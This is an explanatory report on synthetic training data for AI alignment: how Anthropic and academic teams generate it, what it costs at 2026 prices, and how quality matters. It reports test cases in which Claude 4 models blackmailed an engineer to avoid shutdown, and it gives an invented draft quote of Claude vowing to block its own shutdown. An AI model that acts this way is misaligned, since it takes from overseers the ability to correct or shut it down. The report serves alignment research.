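# Synthetic training data for AI alignment: what it costs, how much is needed, and how quality limits the results

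## What synthetic alignment data is and how it is produced

Synthetic alignment data is text that one language model writes and a developer uses to train another, in the hope that the second model will behave as the developer intends. It may be a short story in which an AI system lets its operators switch it off, or a conversation in which an assistant gives honest advice to someone tempted to break a rule. Developers used synthetic data for other purposes first, and much of it serves to teach models mathematics or programming. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used synthetic alignment data to train every production Claude model since Claude Opus 4.5. Developers measure such data in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

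### The training stages and the two forms of data

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected text in the same document form. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still has no standard definition. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the responses in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers or actions, and training adjusts it towards those that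 score well.

Each training stage usually uses less data than the one before. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The ratio is only a convention in the field. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on 33 billion and on 100 billion tokens, the larger of which is twice what Tice and colleagues used in midtraining.

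Synthetic alignment data comes in two forms, which suit different stages of training. One is the synthetic document, which resembles ordinary pretraining text such as an article, story or report. The following example is invented.

> The port had arranged to replace its berth-planning system on Friday. On Wednesday the system found a licence renewal form that would keep it running for another year if nobody looked closely. It moved the form to the top of the morning report and added the note "Someone should decide this before Friday."

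A demonstration is an example conversation or a record of a task in which the assistant behaves as intended. Suppose a laboratory technician writes that a colleague must countersign every change to the freezer alarms, but he has gone home and she knows his password. She wants help wording the log entry. The assistant declines to help her sign in his name, explains that the second signature is there to catch mistakes people make at the end of a long shift, and drafts a message to the supervisor on call.

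The port story teaches the model something about how AI systems behave, while the technician's conversation gives it a reply to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues use documents to teach new knowledge, such as what kind of character Claude is meant to have, because a model has already learned most of what it knows from documents. They suspect that a chat in which the assistant recites unfamiliar facts about itself could teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked. A story can also explain a character's reasons, which is awkward to do in a conversation. They present these explanations as hypotheses and say they do not fully understand why documents work better. They call the document stage "synthetic document fine-tuning", but it uses pretraining-style text and comes before the chat training, so it is closer to midtraining as defined above.

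### Why developers want it

One motive for producing synthetic alignment data is the content of web text about AI. A base model can continue a text in the voice of many characters, and when the text introduces an AI assistant, the model draws on what its training data said about AI. Tice and colleagues call the resulting spread of good and bad behaviour the model's alignment prior. They worry that if the training data about AI consists largely of deception and revolt, the model will predict the same behaviour from itself, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

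It is hard to say how much of that text portrays AI negatively. Finn's essay *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) gives only a round figure of thousands of frightening stories, novels and film scripts. Tice and colleagues filtered their training text with a two-part blocklist. One part covered discussion of AI in general, and the other covered negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. These figures are better read as upper bounds, because the first part also catches friendly and neutral writing about AI. Web text is also limited as a source of good examples, because it can only describe systems that already exist or that somebody has imagined. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, the company tells Claude that it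 is "not the robotic AI of science fiction" and that its training data probably does not reflect the kind of entity each new model is.

The other motive is to fill gaps that post-training leaves. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models given control of a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: training for helpfulness and harmlessness had rewarded such conduct, the conduct was a side effect of training for other skills, or safety training had not covered situations of this kind. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters act in such stories.

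The evidence for that last step is suggestive. When the team gave the AI in a scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more often, as one would expect if the safety training had affected only the character called Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behavior. The practical conclusion depends less on these details. No developer can write a demonstration for every situation in which a model might do harm, so the model's expectations in the remaining situations matter a good deal. Synthetic documents are an attempt to change those expectations directly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* (May 2026), a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program makes a related argument that demonstrations teach a model what to do but not why, and the model then goes wrong in new circumstances.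 Li's team trains the model on memos, reports and blog posts about the intended values before training it on any demonstrations.

### Where the idea came from

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is usually given as the starting point for this research, though it used no synthetic text and did not study the conduct of AI systems. The researchers trained very small models, of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 3.32 billion tokens of existing web text or code. They wanted the models to produce less offensive language, leak less personal information and write tidier Python. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the researchers compared several ways of using the ratings during pretraining. Labelling the bad passages worked best overall. Later writers took up the paper's point about timing. Large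 models are slow to forget what they have learned, and building preferences in from the start gave better results than pretraining in the usual way and correcting the model afterwards.

Academic work then paused for about two years while the idea developed on blogs. Roger Dearnaley recounts this period in *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*. In May 2024 Beren Millidge pointed out how synthetic datasets large enough for pretraining could help with alignment. Running a good model was becoming cheap enough to make such datasets feasible, and generating the training text lets a developer control what the model learns from. In July 2024 Dearnaley proposed training a model entirely on synthetic text, which he estimated would cost tens of billions of dollars. He rejected the simplest version, in which every character in the text acts well, because the resulting model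 would know nothing about real people and might respond badly when it encountered them. His dataset would instead depict humans realistically and AI systems behaving well, with tags to distinguish the two.

Actual projects have been more modest, adding some synthetic text to an otherwise ordinary training run. Tice and colleagues added about 1%. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including text that helps a model understand the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses.

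### How a document gets made

A model asked ten thousand times for a story about a well-behaved AI will produce many versions of the same story. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues have the generator (the model that writes the data, in this case Claude) first produce broad categories of document, then subcategories within each, and then the documents. The version they describe in detail imitates the internet text that would have surrounded a model well aligned with the constitution. It has five layers, and the team inserts a preamble at every layer so that Claude always has the overall purpose in context.

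The preamble is mostly a set of rules. The documents should look real but contain no facts about the world beyond those in the constitution. They should not cite experts, because either the expert or the quotation would be made up. It is better to leave out dates and authors' names. Some documents should be critical of the constitution and others neutral. Many can be off topic, such as a science fiction story in which an AI behaves well, which doesn't need to mention Anthropic. Any quotation from Claude or another real model must agree fully with the constitution, because the model in training could otherwise learn from a bad quotation that this is how it behaves.

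The document below illustrates the layers. Its type and subtype are examples from Kutasov and colleagues, and its contents are invented.

Claude first lists about a hundred document types, such as podcast transcripts. It then divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.

At the third layer, Claude receives that subtype with the full constitution and writes a draft. It can write several drafts for the same subtype in one context, where seeing the earlier ones helps it make the later ones different. Suppose that in one draft the host complains that a company's published good intentions prove nothing. The guest, a Dr Sarah Chen, replies that Claude has cut prescribing errors by a third in the hospitals of Lyon. She then reads out an answer in which Claude says it would block its own shutdown if patients were at risk. The draft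 is lively but breaks several rules. "Sarah" and "Chen" are both on the drafting prompt's list of names to avoid, the guest has credentials, and the hospital figure is made up. The quoted answer also contradicts the constitution, in which Anthropic asks Claude to voice disagreement openly and not to resist legitimate shutdown.

In the fourth layer, a new Claude session with no memory of writing the draft rewrites it. Claude receives the constitution and the document, lists the problems, and writes a better version, or copies the text unchanged if it finds none. In this example, the rewrite turns the guest into an unnamed caller and removes the hospitals. In the new quotation, Claude says that it would argue against the shutdown and then accept it. The host should stay grumpy, since the preamble calls for critical voices. Hosts may not stay grumpy in practice, though, because the team also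 tells Claude to make each document as aligned as possible, and a model could easily take that as a reason to soften them.

In the fifth layer, a grader model scores the transcript for consistency with the constitution, and the transcript is discarded if it scores low. If the rewrite had left in the line about blocking a shutdown, this would be the last chance to catch it. Kutasov and colleagues do not publish the scoring prompt, the cut-off or the share of documents that fail, so it is hard to judge how much the filter contributes.

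The weak point of the design is that Claude writes the text, edits it, and interprets the constitution it must follow. A fresh instance will catch slips that the first one made through haste or a cluttered context. But both have the same training, so if Claude misreads a passage of the constitution, the writer, the editor and any Claude grader will probably misread it in the same way.

In a related experiment, the team used about 12,000 stories totalling some 30 million tokens, or 2,500 tokens each. At that length, a corpus of 300 million tokens, roughly what they eventually assembled from several kinds of document, would hold 120,000 documents. Spread over 3,000 subtypes, that is 40 documents for each subtype, such as sceptical French podcasts, so dividing the corpus into subtypes delays repetition but doesn't prevent it.

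Tice and colleagues started with 2,671 test questions, each of which puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers it a good and a bad option. For each question, their generators wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good option and about as many in which it takes the bad one, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. This produced nearly 15 million documents averaging about 700 tokens, or 11 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's pipeline instead starts from kinds of writing and lets the generator choose the situations. Starting from test questions keeps the training text close to the test, so Tice and colleagues held back a further 1,503 questions for which they generated no documents.

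Demonstrations go through a similar process. For one set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list principles from the constitution relevant to a particular concern, then write types of prompt for each principle, a scenario for each type, and finally the user's message. Claude revised the message and drafted a reply, which a new instance rewrote using the relevant part of the constitution. In one published example, the user is in charge of security for a power grid. Any defence that affects more than 10% of the network needs staff approval, but attacks now move faster than staff can respond, so the user asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

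### Amount, correctness, diversity and realism

People who discuss the "quality" of such data often mean several things at once, and it helps to keep four properties apart.

Amount means the number of synthetic tokens. This number alone can mislead, because the same number of tokens may be a large or small share of the training data. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining, about 1% of the data in each stage. A developer can also train on the same text more than once, which increases the number of synthetic tokens used in training without generating more text.

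From here on, a text is "correct" if the AI in it acts in line with the developer's constitution or model spec, and for acceptable reasons. The text does not have to be factually accurate. The story above is correct in this sense because the berth-planning system acts as it should, even though the port does not exist. An accurate news report about a chatbot that lied to its users would be incorrect because of how the chatbot acted.

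Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, whether in situation, form, tone or only in wording. Tice and colleagues' corpus has many documents for each of a limited number of situations. Another corpus could cover a thousand situations but describe them all in the style of the same blog post.

Realism is how closely the text resembles what it imitates, such as a web page or a message from a real person. It can conflict with the other properties. Real web pages are full of names, dates and links, but Anthropic's pipeline removes these because the generator would have to invent them. In demonstrations, the user's messages are more often the unrealistic part. Kutasov and colleagues criticise synthetic users who introduce themselves by name and write long, well-organised messages, which people seldom do. They also found system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation,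 that described tools or information the model plainly did not have. The model usually pointed this out, so a conversation designed to show good judgement in a dilemma instead showed an assistant disputing the premises.

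## Estimates on paper of the cost of a fully synthetic training set

In July 2024, Dearnaley proposed training a very capable model entirely on synthetic text and estimated the cost in a few paragraphs. He gave every figure to roughly the nearest power of ten. Most of his inputs have changed since then, but his method of calculation still works for any synthetic dataset.

### The 2024 calculation

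He first estimated the number of tokens. Companies that had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to have needed about 10 trillion tokens of well-filtered text. Each GPT generation reputedly had about ten times as many parameters as the one before, and leaks suggested that OpenAI hoped to reach human-level AI at about GPT-6, two generations later. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how best to use a fixed amount of computing power, training tokens should grow in proportion to parameters. Two tenfold increases from 10 trillion give a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens.

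A quadrillion tokens is about ten billion books of 100,000 tokens each. If a competent author charges $10,000 a book, having people write the training set would cost $100 trillion. Dearnaley expected the training run itself to cost about $100 billion, a thousandth of that, so he ruled out human authors and turned to models.

He assumed that models would go over the text ten times on average. A quarter of this work would be writing, and the rest would be reading to grade drafts, check them against each other and pick out difficult cases for closer review. Models would therefore write 2.5 tokens and read 7.5 for each token in the final training set. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $7.50 per million tokens written and $2.50 per million read in batch mode, which is discounted but slower.

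> 2.5 × $7.50 + 7.5 × $2.50 = $37.50 per million tokens kept

For a quadrillion tokens this comes to $37.5 billion, which he rounded to $40 billion. He thought that was a lot to add to a $100 billion training run but not prohibitive. He also expected developers to run short of human text at about that scale and to need a great deal of synthetic text regardless of what they did about alignment. If so, only part of the $40 billion is a cost of alignment.

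Anthropic's spending on computing offers a more recent comparison. A November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Dearnaley's training set would have used up the full annual amount.

His total leaves out the cost of human-written text, though he suggested that people might still write an affordable fraction of the training set, say 0.01%. At his own rate, that is a million books, which adds $10 billion.

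### The general formula

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). The cost of any synthetic dataset is therefore:

> cost = kept tokens × (tokens written per kept token × output price + tokens read per kept token × input price)

Dearnaley's recipe sets the two ratios at 2.5 and 7.5. The ratios in a real pipeline can be very different, mainly because of what goes into the prompts.

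This estimate assumes a document of 2,500 tokens, the average length of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used, and a developer's constitution of 30,000 tokens. One session of the generator drafts the document, a second rewrites it and a third grades it, each with the whole constitution in its prompt. Together they read the constitution three times and the document twice, a total of 95,000 tokens, and write 5,000. If the grader rejects one document in five, the developer has to pay for 1.25 documents for each one it keeps, which raises the totals to 118,750 tokens read and 6,250 written.

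That is 2.5 tokens written and 47.5 read for each token kept. The amount written matches Dearnaley's figure, but the amount read is more than six times as large, and 45 of the 47.5 tokens come from rereading the same constitution. Kutasov and colleagues sometimes have several drafts written in one session, so the model reads the constitution once for all of them.

Reasoning raises the cost, because many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and providers bill it as output even though it never reaches the training set. If a model produces as many reasoning tokens as answer tokens, the output cost doubles. This increase can outweigh a price cut. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 costs $3.69 per task on one set of benchmarks, compared with $3.14 for its predecessor. The newer model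 has cheaper caching, but its reasoning and answers cost more.

Two discounts lower the total. Batch mode halves both prices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Prompt caching lowers the cost of sending the constitution repeatedly, because the provider stores the opening of a prompt after processing it and charges much less when the next prompt starts the same way. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and twice that price if it lasts an hour. Each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The two discounts can be combined if the requests arrive before the cache expires.

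### The cost at November 2026 prices

In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable model on general release. Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest, cost $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same as Haiku 5.5, so the choice of company doesn't change the estimates.

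The table gives the cost of three dataset sizes at Anthropic's batch prices. A quadrillion tokens is Dearnaley's target. Fifteen trillion is roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024, and 150 billion is 1% of that. The last two columns use the example above, with the constitution in every prompt and no caching.

| Tokens kept | Haiku 5.5, Dearnaley's recipe | Fable 5.2, Dearnaley's recipe | Haiku 5.5, constitution in every prompt | Fable 5.2, constitution in every prompt |
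|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $1 billion | $80 billion | $3 billion | $240 billion |
| 15 trillion | $15 million | $1.2 billion | $45 million | $3.6 billion |
| 150 billion | $150,000 | $12 million | $450,000 | $36 million |

Caching removes most of the cost of having the models read the constitution repeatedly. If every reading after the first comes from the cache, the price per million kept tokens falls from $240 to about $65 with Fable 5.2, and from $3 to just under $1 with Haiku 5.5. This is slightly less than Dearnaley's recipe costs, because he has the models read more fresh text. However, Anthropic charges five times as much for any Haiku prompt over 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts towards the limit, so a developer who fills the prompt with earlier drafts to encourage variety could add more to the bill than caching saves.

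The middle row gives the most reason to reassess the 2024 proposal. A fully synthetic training set the size of Llama 3's would cost $1.2 billion with a frontier model, or about eleven days of Anthropic's computing budget. The 150 billion tokens in the bottom row would use less than three hours of that budget.

The table uses retail prices. Anthropic says large customers may get volume discounts, and a company that generates text with its own model pays for chips and electricity without the profit margin. Dearnaley made the same reservation about his figures. The price per token used in the table is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the companies that would generate such a training set.

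### Which prices are falling

The fully synthetic training set that Dearnaley estimated would cost $37.5 billion in 2024 would now cost $1 billion to generate with Haiku 5.5 or $80 billion with Fable 5.2.

Measurements of falling AI prices usually hold ability fixed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to reach 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of ability is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years.

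If the cost of Dearnaley's training set had fallen 13-fold a year from his July 2024 estimate to November 2026, it would now be about $95 million. The Haiku figure is ten times that, which implies a 4.7-fold fall each year. This comparison somewhat understates the fall in prices, because the small models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than GPT-4o was.

There are reasons not to rely on the exact rate. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, notes that the study measures the cost of a whole task, including all the tokens the model uses, and assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Companies may also train models specifically for the benchmarks. Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.23-fold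 fall on another. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can write a believable story about an AI that accepts correction for good reasons.

Dearnaley assumed that the price of the best available model, by contrast, would stay roughly level, because each new generation is larger, which cancels out the savings on the previous one. That assumption has held up fairly well. GPT-4o's batch prices were $2.50 and $7.50, and Fable 5.2's are $4 and $20. In between, Claude Opus 4.1 cost nearly twice as much as Fable 5.2 does now.

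The cost therefore depends heavily on how capable the generator has to be. Dearnaley wanted one about as capable as the model in training. He had seen evidence that models deteriorate when they learn from the output of smaller ones, and thought a generator of equal ability would be good enough if the developer was careful. If he is right, the developer always pays the frontier price, and the 13-fold trend doesn't lower the cost. If the generator only has to understand the constitution and write decent prose, a fixed level of ability is enough and the cost falls every year. The 15 trillion tokens that cost $15 million with Haiku 5.5 would then cost between $1 million and about $3 million a year later.

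In his later post *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, Dearnaley still favours the expensive approach. He advises against giving a small model a short constitution and leaving it to work out the details, and would rather use the best well-aligned models available and a lot of human judgement. A subtle misreading of the constitution, repeated across millions of documents, becomes part of what the next model learns. This risk is unusual, and for ordinary commercial work the advice would be hard to justify. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of the flagships at a sixth of the cost.

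A developer could also have Haiku 5.5 carry out all of Dearnaley's recipe for $1 per million tokens, then have Fable 5.2 read each finished document once for another $4. For 15 trillion tokens, that comes to $75 million instead of $1.2 billion. The saving is real only if Fable can spot Haiku's faults by reading one document at a time, which would not reveal a dull sameness across the whole collection.

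### The number of tokens and the number of passes

The figure of a quadrillion tokens is the weakest part of the estimate. Dearnaley multiplied a guess about GPT-4's training data by two guesses about later generations, and he called the result an upper bound because better algorithms should reduce the data needed. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but the name doesn't indicate how much data they were trained on.

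The scaling law could also underestimate how many tokens a developer would use. Its ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the cost of training a model of a given quality, but developers often go well past that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Tice and colleagues trained even their research models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on more than 70 tokens per parameter. Cost is proportional to the number of tokens, so a tenfold error in the token count causes a tenfold error in the cost estimate.

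Ten passes is also a guess, but it affects the cost much less. A single unchecked draft from a short prompt costs $20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2, and Dearnaley's full recipe costs $80. The rewriting and reviewing he asks for therefore multiply the cost by four, whereas the choice between Haiku and Fable changes it by a factor of 80.

Writing also now makes up a larger share of the cost. In 2024, output cost three times as much as input, and Dearnaley's estimate was split equally between writing and reading. Output now costs five times as much as input, which raises writing's share to five eighths. With either model, reviewing the whole dataset once more adds 5% to the cost, while rewriting it once more adds 30%, since the model has to read the text before rewriting it. A developer short of money would do better to cut rewriting before reviewing, if the reviews are reasonably good at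 finding documents to throw away.

### Whether the whole set must be synthetic

Dearnaley wanted a fully synthetic set because he thought post-training can make a behaviour rare but can't remove it, so a suitable prompt can bring back anything a model learned in pretraining. He planned to prevent this with the tags that distinguish AI behaviour from human behaviour. Software would stop the model whenever it began to generate text outside the AI tags.

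Tags of this kind may not require a quadrillion new tokens. In the comments under the proposal, one reader doubted that a model trained purely on synthetic text could compete with others, and suggested packing many examples into each stretch of training text so that fewer would be needed overall. Dearnaley replied that 10%, 1% or even 0.1% of the dataset might be enough to teach the model what the tags mean, with ordinary human writing making up the rest. He was fairly sure that more would be better, with diminishing returns.

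Making only part of the training set synthetic lowers the cost more than any discount. For a quadrillion-token training set, generating 10% of the data with Fable 5.2 would cost $8 billion, 1% would cost $800 million and 0.1% would cost $80 million. Generating 0.1% with Haiku 5.5 would cost $1 million. Tice and colleagues have since changed the behaviour of their much smaller models with a synthetic share of about 1%.

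In the same exchange, Dearnaley wondered whether 0.1% written by people to a very high standard might beat a large set that models had written badly. It might, but at $10,000 a book, that 0.1% would cost $100 billion, which is more than it would cost to generate the entire quadrillion tokens with Fable 5.2.

A percentage may be the wrong way to measure how much synthetic text is needed. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* lists as an open question whether the amount has to grow in proportion to the rest of the training data, or whether the need levels off once the model has a full picture of how a well-behaved AI acts. The 5.5 billion synthetic tokens that Tice and colleagues added would cost $440,000 by Dearnaley's recipe with Fable 5.2. That expense would be trivial for a model trained on a quadrillion tokens if the same amount were enough, but if the model needed the same 1% share, the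 synthetic text would cost about 1,800 times as much.

At the low end of this range, tokens stop being the main expense. With Haiku 5.5, 150 billion tokens cost about as much as one specialist's salary for a year. Another commenter objected that most of the difficulty is in designing the process that generates the data, and Dearnaley called this entirely fair. Somebody has to decide what an aligned AI would do in thousands of awkward cases, and he proposed hiring authors and journalists to debate them. He also expected developers to go through several rounds of generating a dataset, training a model on it and working out which of the model's faults came from the data. The formula covers only the cost of generating the text once, without any of this labour.

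## Records of what real generation runs have cost

The clearest public record of what synthetic alignment data costs comes from Tice and colleagues, who paid OpenAI and Google about $500 for roughly a billion tokens, or $0.50 per million. They used the companies' batch services. The $500 is a small sum even for an academic team, and most of the money in such a project is spent on other things.

### The $500 corpus and the larger one

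Two small, cheap models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the documents. They wrote each one from a short prompt containing a test question, the action the AI takes, the action it rejects and a few topics. The team varied how long the models reasoned before writing, to make the documents less alike. A caption in the same appendix names GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, instead of GPT-5 Mini, so the exact cost is hard to reconstruct.

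The $500 appears to be for the first version of the corpus, which had 558,897 documents from those two models, so each document cost less than a tenth of a cent. Tice and colleagues give no cost in their description of the later version, which has 11 billion tokens. At the first version's rate per token, it would cost $5,500. But four of its six generators are open-weight models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone with suitable chips can run without paying a provider by the token. Two of those four are reasoning models, which adds to the chip time.

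A developer repeating the first run in November 2026 would pay less. At Haiku 5.5's batch prices, generating a billion tokens from short prompts without reasoning would cost a little under $300.

### The cost of training on the data

Each of the team's full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the H100's rental price as $2.95 an hour in the week to 28 November. At that price, one run would cost about $59,000, or 118 times the cost of the first corpus.

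Other measures of the rental price give a similar cost for a run, between $55,000 and $90,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price at $2.74 an hour for completed deals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Rental prices have been rising while the price of text of a given quality falls, so the gap between them is widening for now. Tice and colleagues used a supercomputing centre in Bristol, so the rental price is what the same work would cost someone without such a sponsor.

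It is fairer to compare the cost of a training run with the cost of the synthetic text used in it. At $0.50 per million tokens, the 5.5 billion tokens in one run would cost $2,750, which is still under 5% of the cost of training. The team trained each variant only once because they could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. One repeat would cost as much as generating 118 billion tokens at their rate.

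Synthetic data takes a smaller share of the total cost as the model being trained gets larger. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another study of alignment during pretraining, reports 790 GH200 chip-hours for training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The GH200 belongs to the same Nvidia generation as the H100, and at the H100's price the run would cost about $2,300. If 1% of the text were synthetic, that would be a billion tokens, and another $500 for generating them would add about a fifth to the cost. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) shows the same trend within one project, where producing the data, including training the generator, took 26.7% of all computing for a model of 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one of 1.1 billion.

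A developer who already has a base model can avoid the full training run. In one variant, Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Their full runs processed about 28 million tokens per chip-hour, so this extra stage would take around 36 chip-hours and cost little more than $100. The 500 million synthetic tokens would cost $250, making the data the larger of two small expenses.

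### Much larger corpora

Developers of general-purpose synthetic data have worked on a far larger scale and kept better records. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compare four open corpora by the chip time needed to generate them. They made one of the four, FinePhrase, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They list 4,000 hours for SYNTH, a corpus from the French company Pleias, but Pleias later reported 6,145 in *It's All Training* (2026), and the table uses that figure. The last two columns price each chip-hour at $2.95.

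| Corpus | Generator | Tokens | H100 hours | Tokens per hour | Total cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million | over $29,500 | over $1.18 |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned small models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million | $18,000 | $0.23 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 1.1 million | $1.04 million | $2.60 |
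| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 33 million | $43,000 | $0.09 |

Generator size explains most of the spread in cost. REWIRE's generator has about 40 times as many parameters as FinePhrase's, and its text cost nearly 30 times as much per token. REWIRE also prompts the model to plan each rewrite first. Niklaus and colleagues think most of that money was wasted, because in their tests generators with more than a billion parameters did not produce more useful training text for most prompts.

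FinePhrase's speed depends partly on the task. Its software guesses several upcoming tokens, and the model checks them all in one step. This works well when the model is rewriting a web page, because much of the wording can be copied from the page. A new story about an AI and its operators has less text to copy, so a small model would probably write it more slowly.

Niklaus and colleagues cite an even larger run for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, which produced two trillion tokens of rephrased text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. At FinePhrase's speed, 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 chip-hours and cost $700,000. At REWIRE's speed, they would cost over $21 million.

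At FinePhrase's generation speed, the 11 billion tokens of alignment data that Tice and colleagues ended up with would cost roughly $1,000, and at REWIRE's slower speed roughly $30,000. That team's open-weight generators are between FinePhrase's and REWIRE's in size. The higher figure is half the cost of one of the team's training runs.

These large corpora teach knowledge and skills, though, so their prices are little help in estimating the cost of teaching a model how to behave. FinePhrase turns web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and math problems. SYNTH starts from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and uses generators to write questions that the articles answer. In both cases a human source supplies the content, and the developers can measure the result with tests that have right answers. For arithmetic, Pleias can change the numbers in a problem and have software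 compute the new solution.

Such data can also contain many mistakes and still be useful. When Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 mathematics problems from the generator they eventually chose, only 68% had complete solutions. A rival model followed the instructions every time, but its text was worse training data, apparently because it was so repetitive. Nobody has shown that this tolerance for mistakes extends to alignment data. An unfinished solution teaches the model little, but a story in which an AI deceives its operators for a good cause may teach it something the developer has to undo.

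SYNTH does teach one behavior, which is to avoid answering every question confidently. Pleias designed a fifth of the questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. When the researchers asked a SYNTH-trained model about 600 subjects outside its source articles, it declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Part of the gap exists because the web-trained model knew more about those subjects. Teaching this behavior added almost nothing to the cost of the corpus. It was also simple to teach, because a generator given the source article can check whether the article answers the question.

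### The price of human writing and judgement

Dearnaley puts the cost of a competent author at $10,000 for a book of 100,000 tokens, or ten cents a token. That is $100,000 per million tokens, 200,000 times what Tice and colleagues paid. At this rate, a 500-token demonstration costs $50. The true cost of a demonstration could well be higher, because the writer spends much of the time deciding what the assistant should do.

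For supervised fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues took 150,000 safety examples from public datasets. Paying people to write that many at $50 per example would cost $7.5 million, which is more than the cost of a hundred of their training runs.

Preference labels are cheaper than demonstrations because the labeller only reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then moves the model towards answers of the preferred kind. If a specialist earns $150,000 a year, or about $75 an hour, and needs four minutes for each pair, a label costs $5. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. At that rate, specialist labels would cost $130,000 for the safety pairs and $1.35 million for the whole set.

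A model can do the same job for much less. If Fable 5.2 reads a 30,000-token constitution, a prompt and two answers, and reasons briefly before choosing, one label costs about 13 cents at batch prices, nearly all of it for reading the constitution. Caching would reduce the cost further. The human label costs about 40 times as much, a far smaller gap than for writing. A developer with a limited budget for people therefore gets more from having them judge answers than write them, at least where they can recognise a good answer faster than they can write one.

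### Costs that token prices leave out

Reported generation costs usually cover only the successful run, but Pleias also counted the other runs in its SYNTH project. The project used 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,145 went to generating the final corpus and the remaining 62% to exploratory development. At the current rental price, the whole project would cost about $47,000. Including development raises the cost per million tokens from $0.23 to $0.59.

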